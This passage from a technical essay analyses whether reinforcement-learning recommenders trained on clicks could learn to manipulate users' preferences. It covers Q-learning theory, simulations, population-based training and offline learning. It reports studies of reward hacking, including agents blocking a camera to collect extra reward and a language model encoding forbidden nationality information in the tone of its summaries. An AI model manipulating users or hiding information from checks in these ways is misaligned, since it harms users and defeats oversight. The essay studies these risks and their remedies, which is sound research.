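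*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) reviews the theory of Q-learning in partially observable Markov decision processes, where part of the state is hidden and the learner works from a summary of its history, such as these counters. Q-learning still converges if the rule that picks actions during training stays fixed, every table entry keeps being visited, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But it converges to the solution of an artificial problem, in which each entry averages over the hidden situations that share a summary. The weights in that average depend on how often each situation arose in training, so two learners that explore differently can end up with different tables, which can't happen when the state is fully visible. In the example above, the entry would approach 0.475 for immediate clicks if training usually showed left-wing items first, and 0.470 if it usually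 showed them last.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove a matching result for a version of Q-learning with an added term that can, for instance, encourage varied actions. Their numerical examples agree with the predicted limits. They also note that ordinary Q-learning converges to a policy that always makes the same choice in the same recorded state, even though a policy that sometimes randomises can do better when the record is incomplete.

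Some results guarantee more than convergence to the solution of an artificial problem. According to *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023), earlier work showed that a learner whose state is a window of recent observations comes close to the optimum under certain stability conditions. That result does not cover the learner here, whose state is six running totals. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a convergence result that does not depend directly on how the learner explores, but it requires histories with the same recorded state to have the same optimal action values. The running totals do not meet this condition, though in the example above they miss it by only about half a percentage point in the chance of the next click.

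*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* gives a bound on how much reward a learner can lose through such a gap. The bound multiplies the errors in predicting rewards and later states by 2/(1 − γ), which is 2,000 at γ = 0.999. An error of 0.005 in the expected reward alone then allows a loss of 10 clicks, in a session where the best policy for a known strong-left user earns fewer than 15. The bound is meant for processes that go on indefinitely, and one tailored to thirty steps would be tighter, but the general version is too loose to show that the learned policy is close to optimal.

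The guarantee that motivated the choice of a table therefore doesn't strictly apply to this simulation. The main finding still holds because it rests on what the policy did in the evaluation sessions. The repeated training runs are also better evidence of stable convergence here than the theorem is. However, the policy has not been proved to be the best one available to a recommender with these six counters.

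### From this simulation to other learners

In the experiment, a standard learning algorithm rewarded only for clicks found a strategy that requires it to identify the user, accept a loss for several steps and then stop at about the right time. This refutes the strong sceptical claim that such an algorithm would never find a strategy this indirect. But every premise holds by design in the experiment, so it can't show how often the premises hold elsewhere.

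Kasirzadeh and Evans accept much of this. They call the environment highly abstracted and say it contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting. They would like to see simulations with more sources, longer sessions, users whose preferences also change for outside reasons, and reactions closer to those researchers have measured in people. Even so, they conclude that recommenders that learn delayed effects and aim at engagement pose "inevitable risks". The simulation supports a narrower claim, because it contains only one kind of reaction, with p chosen large enough for tampering to increase the recommender's total reward.

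They also asked for a replication with deep Q-learning, but no direct one appears to have been published. The closest follow-up is Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which their 2021 version inspired. Sparr represents a user's politics as a number between −1 and 1 and sorts items into seven categories from far left to far right. Items near the user's position pull the user towards them, and distant ones push the user away. Users react more strongly once they have clicked on a number of items, and they may leave if too little interests them.

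Sparr used a fast, parallel form of deep Q-learning to train three learners on the last hundred recommendations and the user's responses. The first learner earned a reward for every click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right items, and the third only for clicks on the three most moderate categories. All three lost a point if the user left. Sparr then tested the learned policies, a random policy and a hand-written policy on the same 1,000 simulated users. The hand-written policy samples different categories for twenty-five items and then keeps recommending the most clicked category.

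| Policy | Share of items clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Deep learner, all clicks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Deep learner, extreme clicks only | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Deep learner, moderate clicks only | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The learner with the ordinary reward changed users' beliefs only a little, mostly by gathering them around the two peaks where the population was already concentrated. Sparr's explanation is that this learner had no incentive to shift anyone. Users at every point on the scale click readily on items that match their views, and suitable items are always available, so a more partisan user yields hardly any more reward than a moderate one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a deep learner would miss the strategy that a table finds when tampering does increase the reward.

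The other two learners did stand to gain from changing users, and they changed them a great deal. The one rewarded for extreme clicks moved users towards about −0.8 or 0.8. It typically built up a user's engagement with mildly partisan items, then switched to extreme ones. It had most trouble with users at the centre, nearly half of whom left. Sparr chose the reward to encourage manipulation but did not program the sequence of recommendations, so a neural network can learn a multi-step strategy for changing simulated users when the reward depends heavily on doing so.

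The results also show a sign of the problem that led Kasirzadeh and Evans to avoid deep learning. The learner with the ordinary reward rarely showed extreme items even to extreme users, treating them like other users on their side. As a result, its click rate was slightly lower than the hand-written policy's, though it kept more users. The network's policy missed an easy gain from showing some users what they already liked. A tampering strategy is harder to learn, because its gain comes only after a series of recommendations that do worse.

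## Whether short-sighted training hides the payoff

A common reply to the worry about tampering is that a learner rewarded only for the next click can't find a strategy whose reward comes later. With γ at 0, every right item in the thirty-item example counts as a loss. If the reply is correct, premise 1 fails for any recommender trained this way, however much tampering would increase later reward. Sparr describes a milder version, in which engineers make the horizon too short for slow changes in a user to show up, but doubts that this always works.

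Some experiments support the reply. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to push one of two blocks into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so an agent should earn only one reward, but it can earn two by first pushing the other block in front of the camera. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but an agent that optimised only one step ahead, with guidance about which moves were useful, did not.

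The same work also found limits to the protection. Short-sighted training doesn't discourage a single action that is rewarded immediately, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also fails if the immediate reward depends on later events. In another task, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and the loan decision was then based on the rewritten text. When the reward for rewriting depended on a frozen model's later decision, the language model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though it was optimising one step at a time. Similarly, a recommender whose immediate reward is a forecast of future engagement would still be optimising for the long term.

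Krueger and colleagues studied a less obvious failure, in which the reward is immediate but the learner still gives up some of it for later reward.

### Two tests that a myopic learner should pass

In each of their two unit tests, a learner can sacrifice a little performance now to perform better later. A learner that does so fails the test.

In the supervised-learning test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so guessing 0 for each minimizes the expected loss in the current round. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first number is exactly 0 if the program's previous guess for the second was above 0.5, and varies otherwise. Guessing just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but it removes the first number's variance from the next round's loss. Doing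 this every round therefore lowers the average loss in the long run if that variance is more than 0.25.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did on the previous step, defecting earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should defect, so cooperating counts as failing the test. Cooperating resembles showing a right-leaning item to the left-leaning user, since both reduce reward now but raise it by more later.

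The agent can't observe its previous move. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, and a policy-gradient method with γ = 0 adjusts that number. Agents trained this way almost always passed. The plain supervised learner also passed its test, so short-sighted training worked on these problems, consistent with the common reply.

### Adding selection between learners

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, without changing the rewards. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced this method for tuning networks while they train. Many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure compares their performance, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The method often improves results. In the 2017 paper, training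 40 learners this way raised a game-playing agent's average score on a set of tasks from 93 to 106 percent of human performance.

Population-based training copies a network's weights as well as its settings, so it can spread a behaviour directly. If one learner happens to behave in a way that scores well, many may soon behave the same way.

With this outer loop and a large population, learners often failed both unit tests. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that learners cooperated more in larger populations and when selection was more frequent. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives the procedure more chances to copy it.

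One explanation is that selection takes a longer view than the learners do. Compared with cooperating throughout, an agent that defects for T steps gains 0.5 on each step and loses 1 on every step after the first, for a total difference of

0.5T − (T − 1)

Over T steps, a defector earns 0.5 more than a cooperator when T is 1, the same when T is 2, and 4 less when T is 10. An outer loop that adds up ten steps of reward therefore favours cooperators, even though each learner's own training favours defection. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

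But a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. It also scored learners only on the last step of each interval, so it never added up rewards over time. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) criticises the method as greedy, because favouring whatever performs best now can lead to worse results later in training.

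Krueger and colleagues' other explanation is that a learner's current action is correlated with its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector tends to earn −0.5. Selection based on a single step's earnings therefore copies the cooperator, although both learners would have earned more on that step by defecting.

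They illustrate this with five learners that change only through selection. All five cooperate and earn 0, until learner A switches to defecting and earns 0.5. Selection copies A's policy over learner B's. On the next step, B defects for the first time and earns 0.5, while A defects again and earns −0.5, so selection overwrites A with a copy of B, which also defects. After that, neither has earlier cooperation to exploit, so both earn −0.5 while the other three still earn 0. Selection begins to replace the defectors with cooperators, and within a few more steps all five cooperate again.

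### A myopic Q-learner that cooperated

Correlation can also mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma with γ at 0 and ε at 0.1. The learner averaged the rewards each action had earned. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, regardless of which action came next, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect.

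An ε-greedy learner doesn't produce such balanced data, because it takes the action it prefers on 95 percent of steps. Suppose that it has preferred cooperation for 90 percent of its history and defection for the rest, in streaks long enough that the moments of switching hardly matter. A typical hundred steps then look like this:

| Move | Number of steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating while it prefers cooperation | 85.5 | −0.05 |
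| Cooperating while it prefers defection | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| Defecting while it prefers cooperation | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Defecting while it prefers defection | 9.5 | −0.45 |

Across all these steps, cooperating averages about −0.06 and defecting about −0.16. The learner therefore rates cooperation higher, even though defecting would have earned half a point more on every step where it cooperated. Its defections usually followed another defection, which lowers the average for defecting.

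The preference isn't stable. While the learner cooperates, its occasional exploratory defections earn 0.5 and raise its estimate for defecting until it switches. A run of defections then earns −0.5 a step and lowers that estimate again. In this simplified calculation, the estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal when the learner prefers cooperation about 94 percent of the time. Allowing for exploration, it cooperates on about 89 percent of steps.

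The experiments gave similar numbers. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In a larger set of 30 runs that includes those five, the learner learned to defect in 20 and failed to in ten. The failures persisted when the runs went on for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, though nobody has proved they would last forever.

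However, the failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues set the initial previous move to cooperation and gave the learner one invented memory, in which defecting had earned −0.5. Otherwise, the learner always ended up defecting. This shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it isn't evidence that myopic Q-learners usually fail in this way.

Economists have found a related effect between pairs of learners. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other without any memory of past moves. When the gains from cooperation were large, the pair alternated between both cooperating and both defecting, and cooperated most of the time. Each learner rarely tries the action it rates lower, so its estimate of that action's value goes out of date, and the two learners'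 errors become correlated. The effect disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated learners with γ at 0.9, but in their theory the amount of cooperation doesn't depend on γ. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found that it does. When they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.01, cooperation fell substantially unless the gains from it were large. They also proved that if exploration is rare enough but never stops, the learners defect almost all the time in the long run. This can take extremely long, especially when γ is high. Short-sightedness therefore makes this kind of accidental cooperation less durable, at least between two learners. The proof doesn't cover a learner playing against its own past moves.

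### Drift on a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click on. The site uses that prediction to choose the article in the top position. Users of that type then become more interested in the kind of article they saw, and their chance of returning changes with how much it interested them. The network's own training rewards only accurate prediction of the current click.

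Each trial had 20 networks, each with its own copy of the site. In 20 trials, population-based training copied the most accurate networks over the least accurate every ten steps. Another 20 matching trials ran without this selection. Selection made accuracy rise sooner, users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left.

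Any accurate network shows people the same topics again and again, so faster drift doesn't by itself show that selection favoured networks for changing their users. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks with the same accuracy. Above about 60 percent accuracy, networks from the selected populations caused more change than the others, while at low accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners can take advantage of the incentive to change users.

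This comparison only partly solves the problem, because drift also makes users easier to predict, which raises accuracy. The overall pattern also depended on the model's settings, holding when the site began with a roughly even mix of users and when that mix changed faster than individual interests did.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping. They ran as many copies of an environment as there were learners and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma then raises the score of the competitor that arrives next instead of its own.

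With context swapping, every Q-learner passed the unit tests, and failures fell almost to the level of training without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

On the news site, context swapping made no significant difference to drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the technique doesn't suit this problem because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues add that learners eventually return to the copies they have changed, so swapping weakens the incentive to change them but doesn't remove it. When they ran the simulation again, context swapping at first reduced drift by slowing learning. Later it made the networks more accurate,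 and users' interests drifted further than without it.

### Selection that gives no credit for changed interests

Farquhar and colleagues ran the news simulation with 100 random seeds to test their remedy, a path-specific objective like the one in their ice-cream example. Under this objective, a network could gain by attracting loyal users but not by changing users' interests. They applied it to the score that population-based training used to select networks, so the score now measured how well each network would have done if it had not influenced users' interests.

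Calculating that score requires an assumption about how interests would otherwise have developed. In one version, they stayed fixed at their starting values. In another, they developed as simulated under random recommendations, and in a third, each user's favourite topic became slightly more attractive at every step. All three versions reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and the random-recommendation version did slightly better than the others. The mix of users still changed about as fast as before, which is what Farquhar and colleagues intended.

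This is better evidence about selection than the comparison between training with and without it, because both groups of networks went through population-based training. Their accuracy was similar, but users' interests drifted less when selection did not reward networks for changing them. The ordinary selection score had therefore been favouring networks that changed their users' interests, even though each network's own training took only the current click into account.

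Users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objectives, as they do in this simulation even when recommendations are random. Farquhar and colleagues call a system stable if actions that aren't aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Their simulated users are not stable in this sense, because they become more interested in whatever they see. Real users might not be stable either. Outside a simulation, it would also be hard to isolate the effects that path-specific objectives exclude.

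### When short-sightedness protects users

In the thirty-item example, plain myopic training does protect the user. A right item has a 0.1 chance of a click whatever came before it, while a left item has at least a 0.4 chance. The kind of correlation that misled the Q-learner doesn't help right items, because the extra clicks come only on left items and training attributes them to those items. Correlation would be a bigger concern for an item that creates demand for itself, such as a serial that few people enjoy until they have seen several episodes.

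But an outer loop that selects policies by their clicks over whole sessions would favour tampering at p = 1.10. A policy that begins with one right item and then shows only left items averages 12.86 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left items. Selection based only on the end of a session could favour tampering even when it loses clicks overall. At p = 1.02, the same policy averages 11.93 clicks over the session, slightly fewer than 12, but it averages 4.08 instead of 4 over the last ten items because the loss comes at the beginning. An operator who compares versions of a recommender by their users' engagement in the final week of a trial could likewise favour a version that tampers with users, even if it lowers engagement over the whole trial.

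In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues expect that repeated retraining and tuning could push short-term recommenders towards long-term manipulation in this way. Platforms do have outer loops, since they use A/B tests to choose between versions, as YouTube does in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026).

Setting γ to 0 therefore protects users from tampering only if the immediate reward includes no forecast of later engagement and no process outside the learner selects for later results. With Q-learning, the benefits of earlier actions must also not appear in the data as effects of later ones. Even when these conditions hold, users' preferences can continue to drift.

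An outer loop doesn't guarantee tampering either. It can only select among existing policies, and myopic training constantly pushes each learner away from right items. In the prisoner's dilemma, population-based training overcame this pressure only with enough learners and frequent enough selection.

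## Whether the learner would ever try the strategy

Premise 2 of the argument for discovery requires coverage, meaning that the training data contain the recommendation sequences the strategy needs. For the thirty-item user at p = 1.10, the strategy needs seven right items followed by twenty-three left ones. A learner's chance of trying this sequence depends on how the user's reaction builds up.

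### Two users with the same best strategy

The user in the thirty-item example changes gradually, a little with each right item. Now imagine another user, who has a threshold. Seven right items in a row raise this user's click probability for left items from 0.4 to 0.75 all at once, and a shorter run does nothing. The best strategy earns 17.95 clicks from either user, but the totals on the way there are very different:

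| Right items shown first | Clicks, gradual user | Clicks, threshold user | Random choice opens this way once in | 10 percent exploration opens this way once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | – | – |
| 1 | 12.86 | 11.7 | 3 sessions | 30 sessions |
| 2 | 13.75 | 11.4 | 9 | 900 |
| 3 | 14.67 | 11.1 | 27 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 15.63 | 10.8 | 81 | 810,000 |
| 5 | 16.61 | 10.5 | 243 | 24 million |
| 6 | 17.61 | 10.2 | 729 | 729 million |
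| 7 | 17.95 | 17.95 | 2,187 | 22 billion |

The last column is for an ε-greedy learner that already prefers left items. It picks one of the three sources at random on 10 percent of steps, so it shows a right item on one step in thirty.

With the gradual user, one session in thirty opens with a right item, which is often enough for the learner to detect that this opening is better. After about forty such sessions, or roughly 1,200 sessions in total, the gain of 0.86 clicks is twice its standard error. Once the learner regularly opens with a right item, it can learn in the same way that a second one helps, then a third. A learner that compares whole sessions and adopts one improvement at a time would need something like 10,000 sessions to learn to show all seven.

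With the threshold user, the same learner would open only about one session in 22 billion with the full run. Runs that begin later can also gain clicks overall if they finish by the twenty-third item, but these occur in only about one session in 1.3 billion. Meanwhile, every shorter run loses clicks, so the learner's experience counts against the strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated partisans who react gradually, so their learner's success is evidence about strategies that increase reward from the first step or two. It doesn't show whether a learner would find a strategy with a long threshold.

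### Combination locks

Theorists have studied problems like the threshold user for decades under the name "combination lock". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which a learner must choose correctly between two actions H times in a row. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last correct choice. A learner that chooses at random succeeds once in 2ᴴ attempts, or about once in a billion when H is 30.

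*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration does badly here. If all the estimates start at zero, a failed attempt doesn't change them, because its reward is also zero. This is true even when the attempt fails only at the last step. Locks are still a standard way to prove that a problem is hard. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses them to build its impossibility results.

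The threshold user is harder for the learner than a plain lock in one respect, because left items earn a steady reward that draws the learner away from the solution. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this effect with an agent that must cross a grid in thirteen moves to reach a goal. Small rewards along the correct path make the task easy for an ε-greedy learner. If the same kind of reward leads into the wrong corner, the learner goes there and then needs exponentially many attempts to find the goal.

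Their explanation is that ε-greedy exploration mostly samples behaviour close to the current policy. It doesn't need the best policy to be nearby, only some better one. They measure this with a quantity α, which is the largest value, over all alternative policies, of

(improvement in reward) / √c

where c reflects how much more often the alternative visits the relevant situations than exploration does. The number of sessions that a learner may spend on a poor policy grows with 1/α², and Dann and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. From a feed of left items, the gradual user offers an improvement of 0.86 clicks at a c of about 30. The threshold user offers 5.95 clicks, but at a c of about 30⁷. By this measure, the threshold user takes on the order of ten million times as many sessions.

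A learner can do far better if it explores deliberately. Optimistic methods add a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the learner has rarely tried in a given situation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that such a method opens locks in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. Suppose that a recommender's record includes the length of the current run of right items. After a run of one, the learner has rarely tried a second right item, so that action earns a bonus, and then a third does too. The learner extends the run one item at a time and soon reaches seven, even though the clicks have given no sign that longer runs help. In an experiment with a randomised lock, *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) calculated that uniform exploration would reach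 the reward about once in a million attempts at a length of twenty. A neural-network learner with an exploration bonus eventually performed reasonably well on the task.

The bonus helps because the record distinguishes only a few situations. It would help much less if the user responded only to one particular sequence of seven different items. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that when a lock gives no visible sign of progress, the number of attempts needed to open it grows exponentially with its length for every learner. With three sources there are at most 2,187 sequences of seven, but with a hundred kinds of item there are 100 trillion.

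### How far ahead a learner must look

Locks are worst cases, and learners that explore at random often succeed in practice. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) set out to explain when this happens in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They computed the exact consequences of every action in 155 environments from common benchmarks, mainly Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds.

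In about two thirds of these environments, a learner could act optimally by choosing, at every step, whichever action would be best if all later actions were random. PPO, a popular policy-gradient method that uses neural networks, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and in only 15 of the 51 without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a general measure. Imagine a procedure that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each sequence with m sessions of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. With A actions, the effective horizon is

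H = k + log_A m

for the cheapest combination of k and m that finds the optimal policy at least half the time. The procedure then needs T² × Aᴴ steps of experience in an environment that lasts T steps. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a reward, H is small, and it stays small even when all those rewards arrive together at the end. A delay in the payoff therefore doesn't make a strategy hard to find, provided that doing part of it earns part of the payoff.

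The measure predicted with 86 percent accuracy whether PPO would solve an environment within five million steps, and did equally well for deep Q-learning. The original analysis covered only deterministic environments, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to environments with chance events. When every action had a 25 percent chance of being replaced by the previous one, an agent could still nearly solve more than half of the environments by choosing each action as if all later actions would be random.

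The procedure applies to the thirty-item example because clicks, though random, don't change either user, so the best plan is a fixed sequence. However, random play gives a less tidy contrast than one might expect:

| What follows the lookahead | Gradual user | Threshold user |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 1 step finds one right item, 8 steps find six, 15 steps find all seven | 7 steps find all seven |
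| Left items | 1 step finds all seven | 7 steps find all seven |

Random play makes the gradual user look harder than the threshold user. A third of the items it shows are right-wing, so it polarises the gradual user anyway. It then gains few clicks from the change, because only a third of its items are left-wing. Showing an extra right-wing item at the start therefore earns only 0.04 more clicks than showing a left-wing one, and a second isn't worth showing.

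A deployed recommender rarely starts from random play, though. Laidlaw and colleagues let any starting policy replace the random one, and they report that the measure also predicts how much a pretrained policy helps. The natural starting policy here is the feed of left items, which a recommender learns first because it brings immediate reward. If the recommender returns to that feed after trying a right item, each right item visibly raises the total reward for the gradual user, so one step of lookahead is enough. For the threshold user, the learner must still search all 2,187 sequences of seven items.

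These calculations treat each situation separately. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their original measure does not account for a network's ability to generalise between situations. Their evidence comes from games, so the measure's accuracy for recommenders is unknown.

### Learning from logs

Many recommenders don't explore while they learn, because engineers train them on logs of what an earlier version showed and how users responded. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the analyst has a fixed log and can't change the choices that produced it (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

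A common way to evaluate a new policy from old logs is importance weighting. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the formula for single recommendations:

estimated reward = (1/n) Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the context, yᵢ is the item shown, and rᵢ is the reward. The policy π₀ produced the log, and π is the policy being evaluated. An item that π would show twice as often as π₀ counts double. The weight of a whole session is the product of the weights of its individual recommendations.

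Suppose the log comes from the recommender that prefers left items and explores 10 percent of the time. To evaluate a policy of one right item and then twenty-nine left ones, the estimator gives each matching session a weight of about 222. For the policy with seven right items, the weight is about 107 billion. Unless the log is enormous, it contains no session that matches this second policy, and any matching session it does contain dominates the estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with sequence length.

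Importance weighting also requires common support: the old policy must have had some chance of showing everything the new one might show. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that without it, the estimator effectively counts the missing actions as earning zero. If the old policy showed only left items, the estimate for the tampering strategy is therefore 0 clicks instead of 17.95, however many sessions the log contains. The error can also go the other way. If an operator scores every outcome as a loss between −1 and 0, zero is the best possible score, so the estimator overrates untried actions. A learner might then choose a tampering strategy, but this wouldn't count as discovering it, because the choice would result from how the estimator treats missing data.

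A log can also contain many right items but lack the sequence the strategy needs. If they always appear one or two at a time, the log contains no evidence about how a run of seven affects the threshold user. Q-learning doesn't need the whole sequence in one session, because it can combine parts of different sessions. For the gradual user, it could combine sessions that reach three right items with others that go from three to four. But each step still has to appear in some session, including the threshold user's step from six to seven.

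Cautious offline methods make rare sequences even less likely to be chosen. They judge a policy by a deliberately low estimate where data are scarce, or they forbid it to stray far from the log. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for missing support:

- **Dropping unsupported actions** rules the run of seven out completely.
- **Filling in rewards with a model** could work for the gradual user, since the effect of one or two right items suggests that more would help. The same model would wrongly predict that a seventh right item does nothing to the threshold user.
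- **Limiting how often a policy may take unsupported actions** keeps the learner close to what the old policy did. Sachdeva and colleagues found this remedy particularly effective.

Even after one lucky session with the full run, a cautious learner shouldn't adopt the strategy. The run gets about 18 clicks, but about one ordinary session in fifty gets at least that many by chance.

Keeping a new policy close to the log gives less protection against gradual strategies when engineers retrain repeatedly. Such a policy may still open with one right item if this led to higher reward in the log. Its own log will then contain many more sessions with two right items, so the next version can go a step further.

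Engineers can also fill gaps in a log on purpose. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) add a small amount of live exploration aimed at the unsupported actions and prove that this recovers the best policy. But their setting has no delayed effects. Trying right items one at a time would reveal the gradual user's reaction but not the threshold user's.

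### Guarantees for recommenders whose users adapt

Some theoretical results seem more favourable to discovery, because they guarantee good performance even when recommendations change what users want. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022), the recommender repeatedly shows one user a short menu, and the user picks an item. The chance of picking each item depends on the user's memory, defined as each item's share of their past choices. The recommender has to learn how memory affects preferences.

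Such guarantees concern regret, which is how much less reward an algorithm earns than some benchmark. Over T rounds, the regret of Agarwal and Brown's algorithm grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, though halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions: the recommender must know how memory is updated, every item must keep some minimum appeal, and observations in a small region must be enough to work out the user's behaviour everywhere. Simple polynomial responses meet the last condition, but piecewise ones, such as thresholds, generally don't. Agarwal and Brown show that if a learner has to observe the user in many widely separated states of memory, the time required can grow exponentially, because reaching each new state means outweighing everything the user chose before.

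The benchmark matters even more than the conditions, because it includes only mixes of choices that the recommender could bring about whatever the state of the user's memory. The recommender never has to change the user first to reach such a mix, so low regret is no evidence that the algorithm finds tampering strategies. Agarwal and Brown also considered a more ambitious benchmark, the best fixed way of choosing menus. No algorithm can guarantee to approach it, even with full knowledge of the user's preferences, because some later rewards are available only to a recommender that committed early to an irreversible course, before it could know which course would be rewarded.

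Agarwal and Brown's follow-up, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), comes closer to tampering. In its model, users gradually forget old choices at a rate given to the recommender. If an item's appeal also stays roughly proportional to its share of the user's memory, an algorithm can compete with almost any mix of items by deliberately shifting what is in that memory. It may bring the user to choose the most profitable item in nearly every round.

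Such a user's liking for an item grows gradually, in proportion to how often they choose it. Without that proportionality, the results are negative. For users with short memories, Agarwal and Brown construct smooth preferences under which every algorithm keeps losing a constant amount per round for a time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of items.

Neither guarantee covers the thirty-item user, who reacts against items just by seeing them. The bounds apply to long interactions with one person, and the bound for steering users contains the fourth power of the number of items, so it is uninformative about thirty recommendations. Agarwal and Brown also designed their algorithms around the knowledge that users change, whereas an ordinary engagement learner would have to discover this.

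### Which strategies are cheap to find

Ordinary exploration is enough to find a tampering strategy when each small step towards it already increases clicks. Smaller increases take more sessions to notice. At p = 1.03, a first right item adds 0.048 clicks, and the learner with 10 percent exploration would need about 375,000 sessions to notice it, compared with 1,200 at p = 1.10. That learner can also find strategies with short thresholds, since it opens with three right items once in 27,000 sessions.

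Some strategies require a long run of recommendations that lose reward before they have any effect. A learner is unlikely to find one of these unless it explores deliberately, starts from a policy that already contains much of the run, or has a log in which the run occurred for some other reason, such as a week of one-sided news. The odds also depend heavily on the details of the threshold. If seven right items in total were enough, in any order, the ε-greedy learner would reach the threshold early enough to benefit about once in 140,000 sessions, instead of once in 1.3 billion.

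Differences between users can also make the average gain build gradually instead of appearing only at a threshold. Suppose that most users need seven right items in a row but a few change after just one. When a session opens with a right item, the recommender gains 9.85 clicks from each of those few and loses 0.3 clicks on each of the others. Opening every session with a right item therefore increases average clicks once about 3 percent of users are this easily moved, and that gain would appear in the data of a learner that pools all its users.

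## Whether the learner can see that users have changed

Premise 3 of the argument for discovery requires that a recommender's observations, mainly clicks, reveal how users have changed. A recommender can follow a fixed schedule without tracking anyone's opinions, but to learn that schedule it would still have to detect that right items lead to more clicks later.

### Estimating a hidden state from clicks

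The standard way to handle a hidden user state is to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the user might be in, given everything the recommender has shown and how the user responded. After each recommendation a and response z, the recommender updates its belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over the user's possible earlier states s and predicts how the recommendation has changed the user. The factor P(z | s′) then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observed response was likely.

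Suppose that half of left-leaning users react to right items with p = 1.10 and the other half don't react. After seven right items, the recommender should assign equal probability to a user's click probability for left items being 0.75 and to it still being 0.40. If the user clicks on the next left item, the probability that this user has changed rises from 50 to 65 percent. If the user instead clicks on four of the next five left items, it rises to 84 percent.

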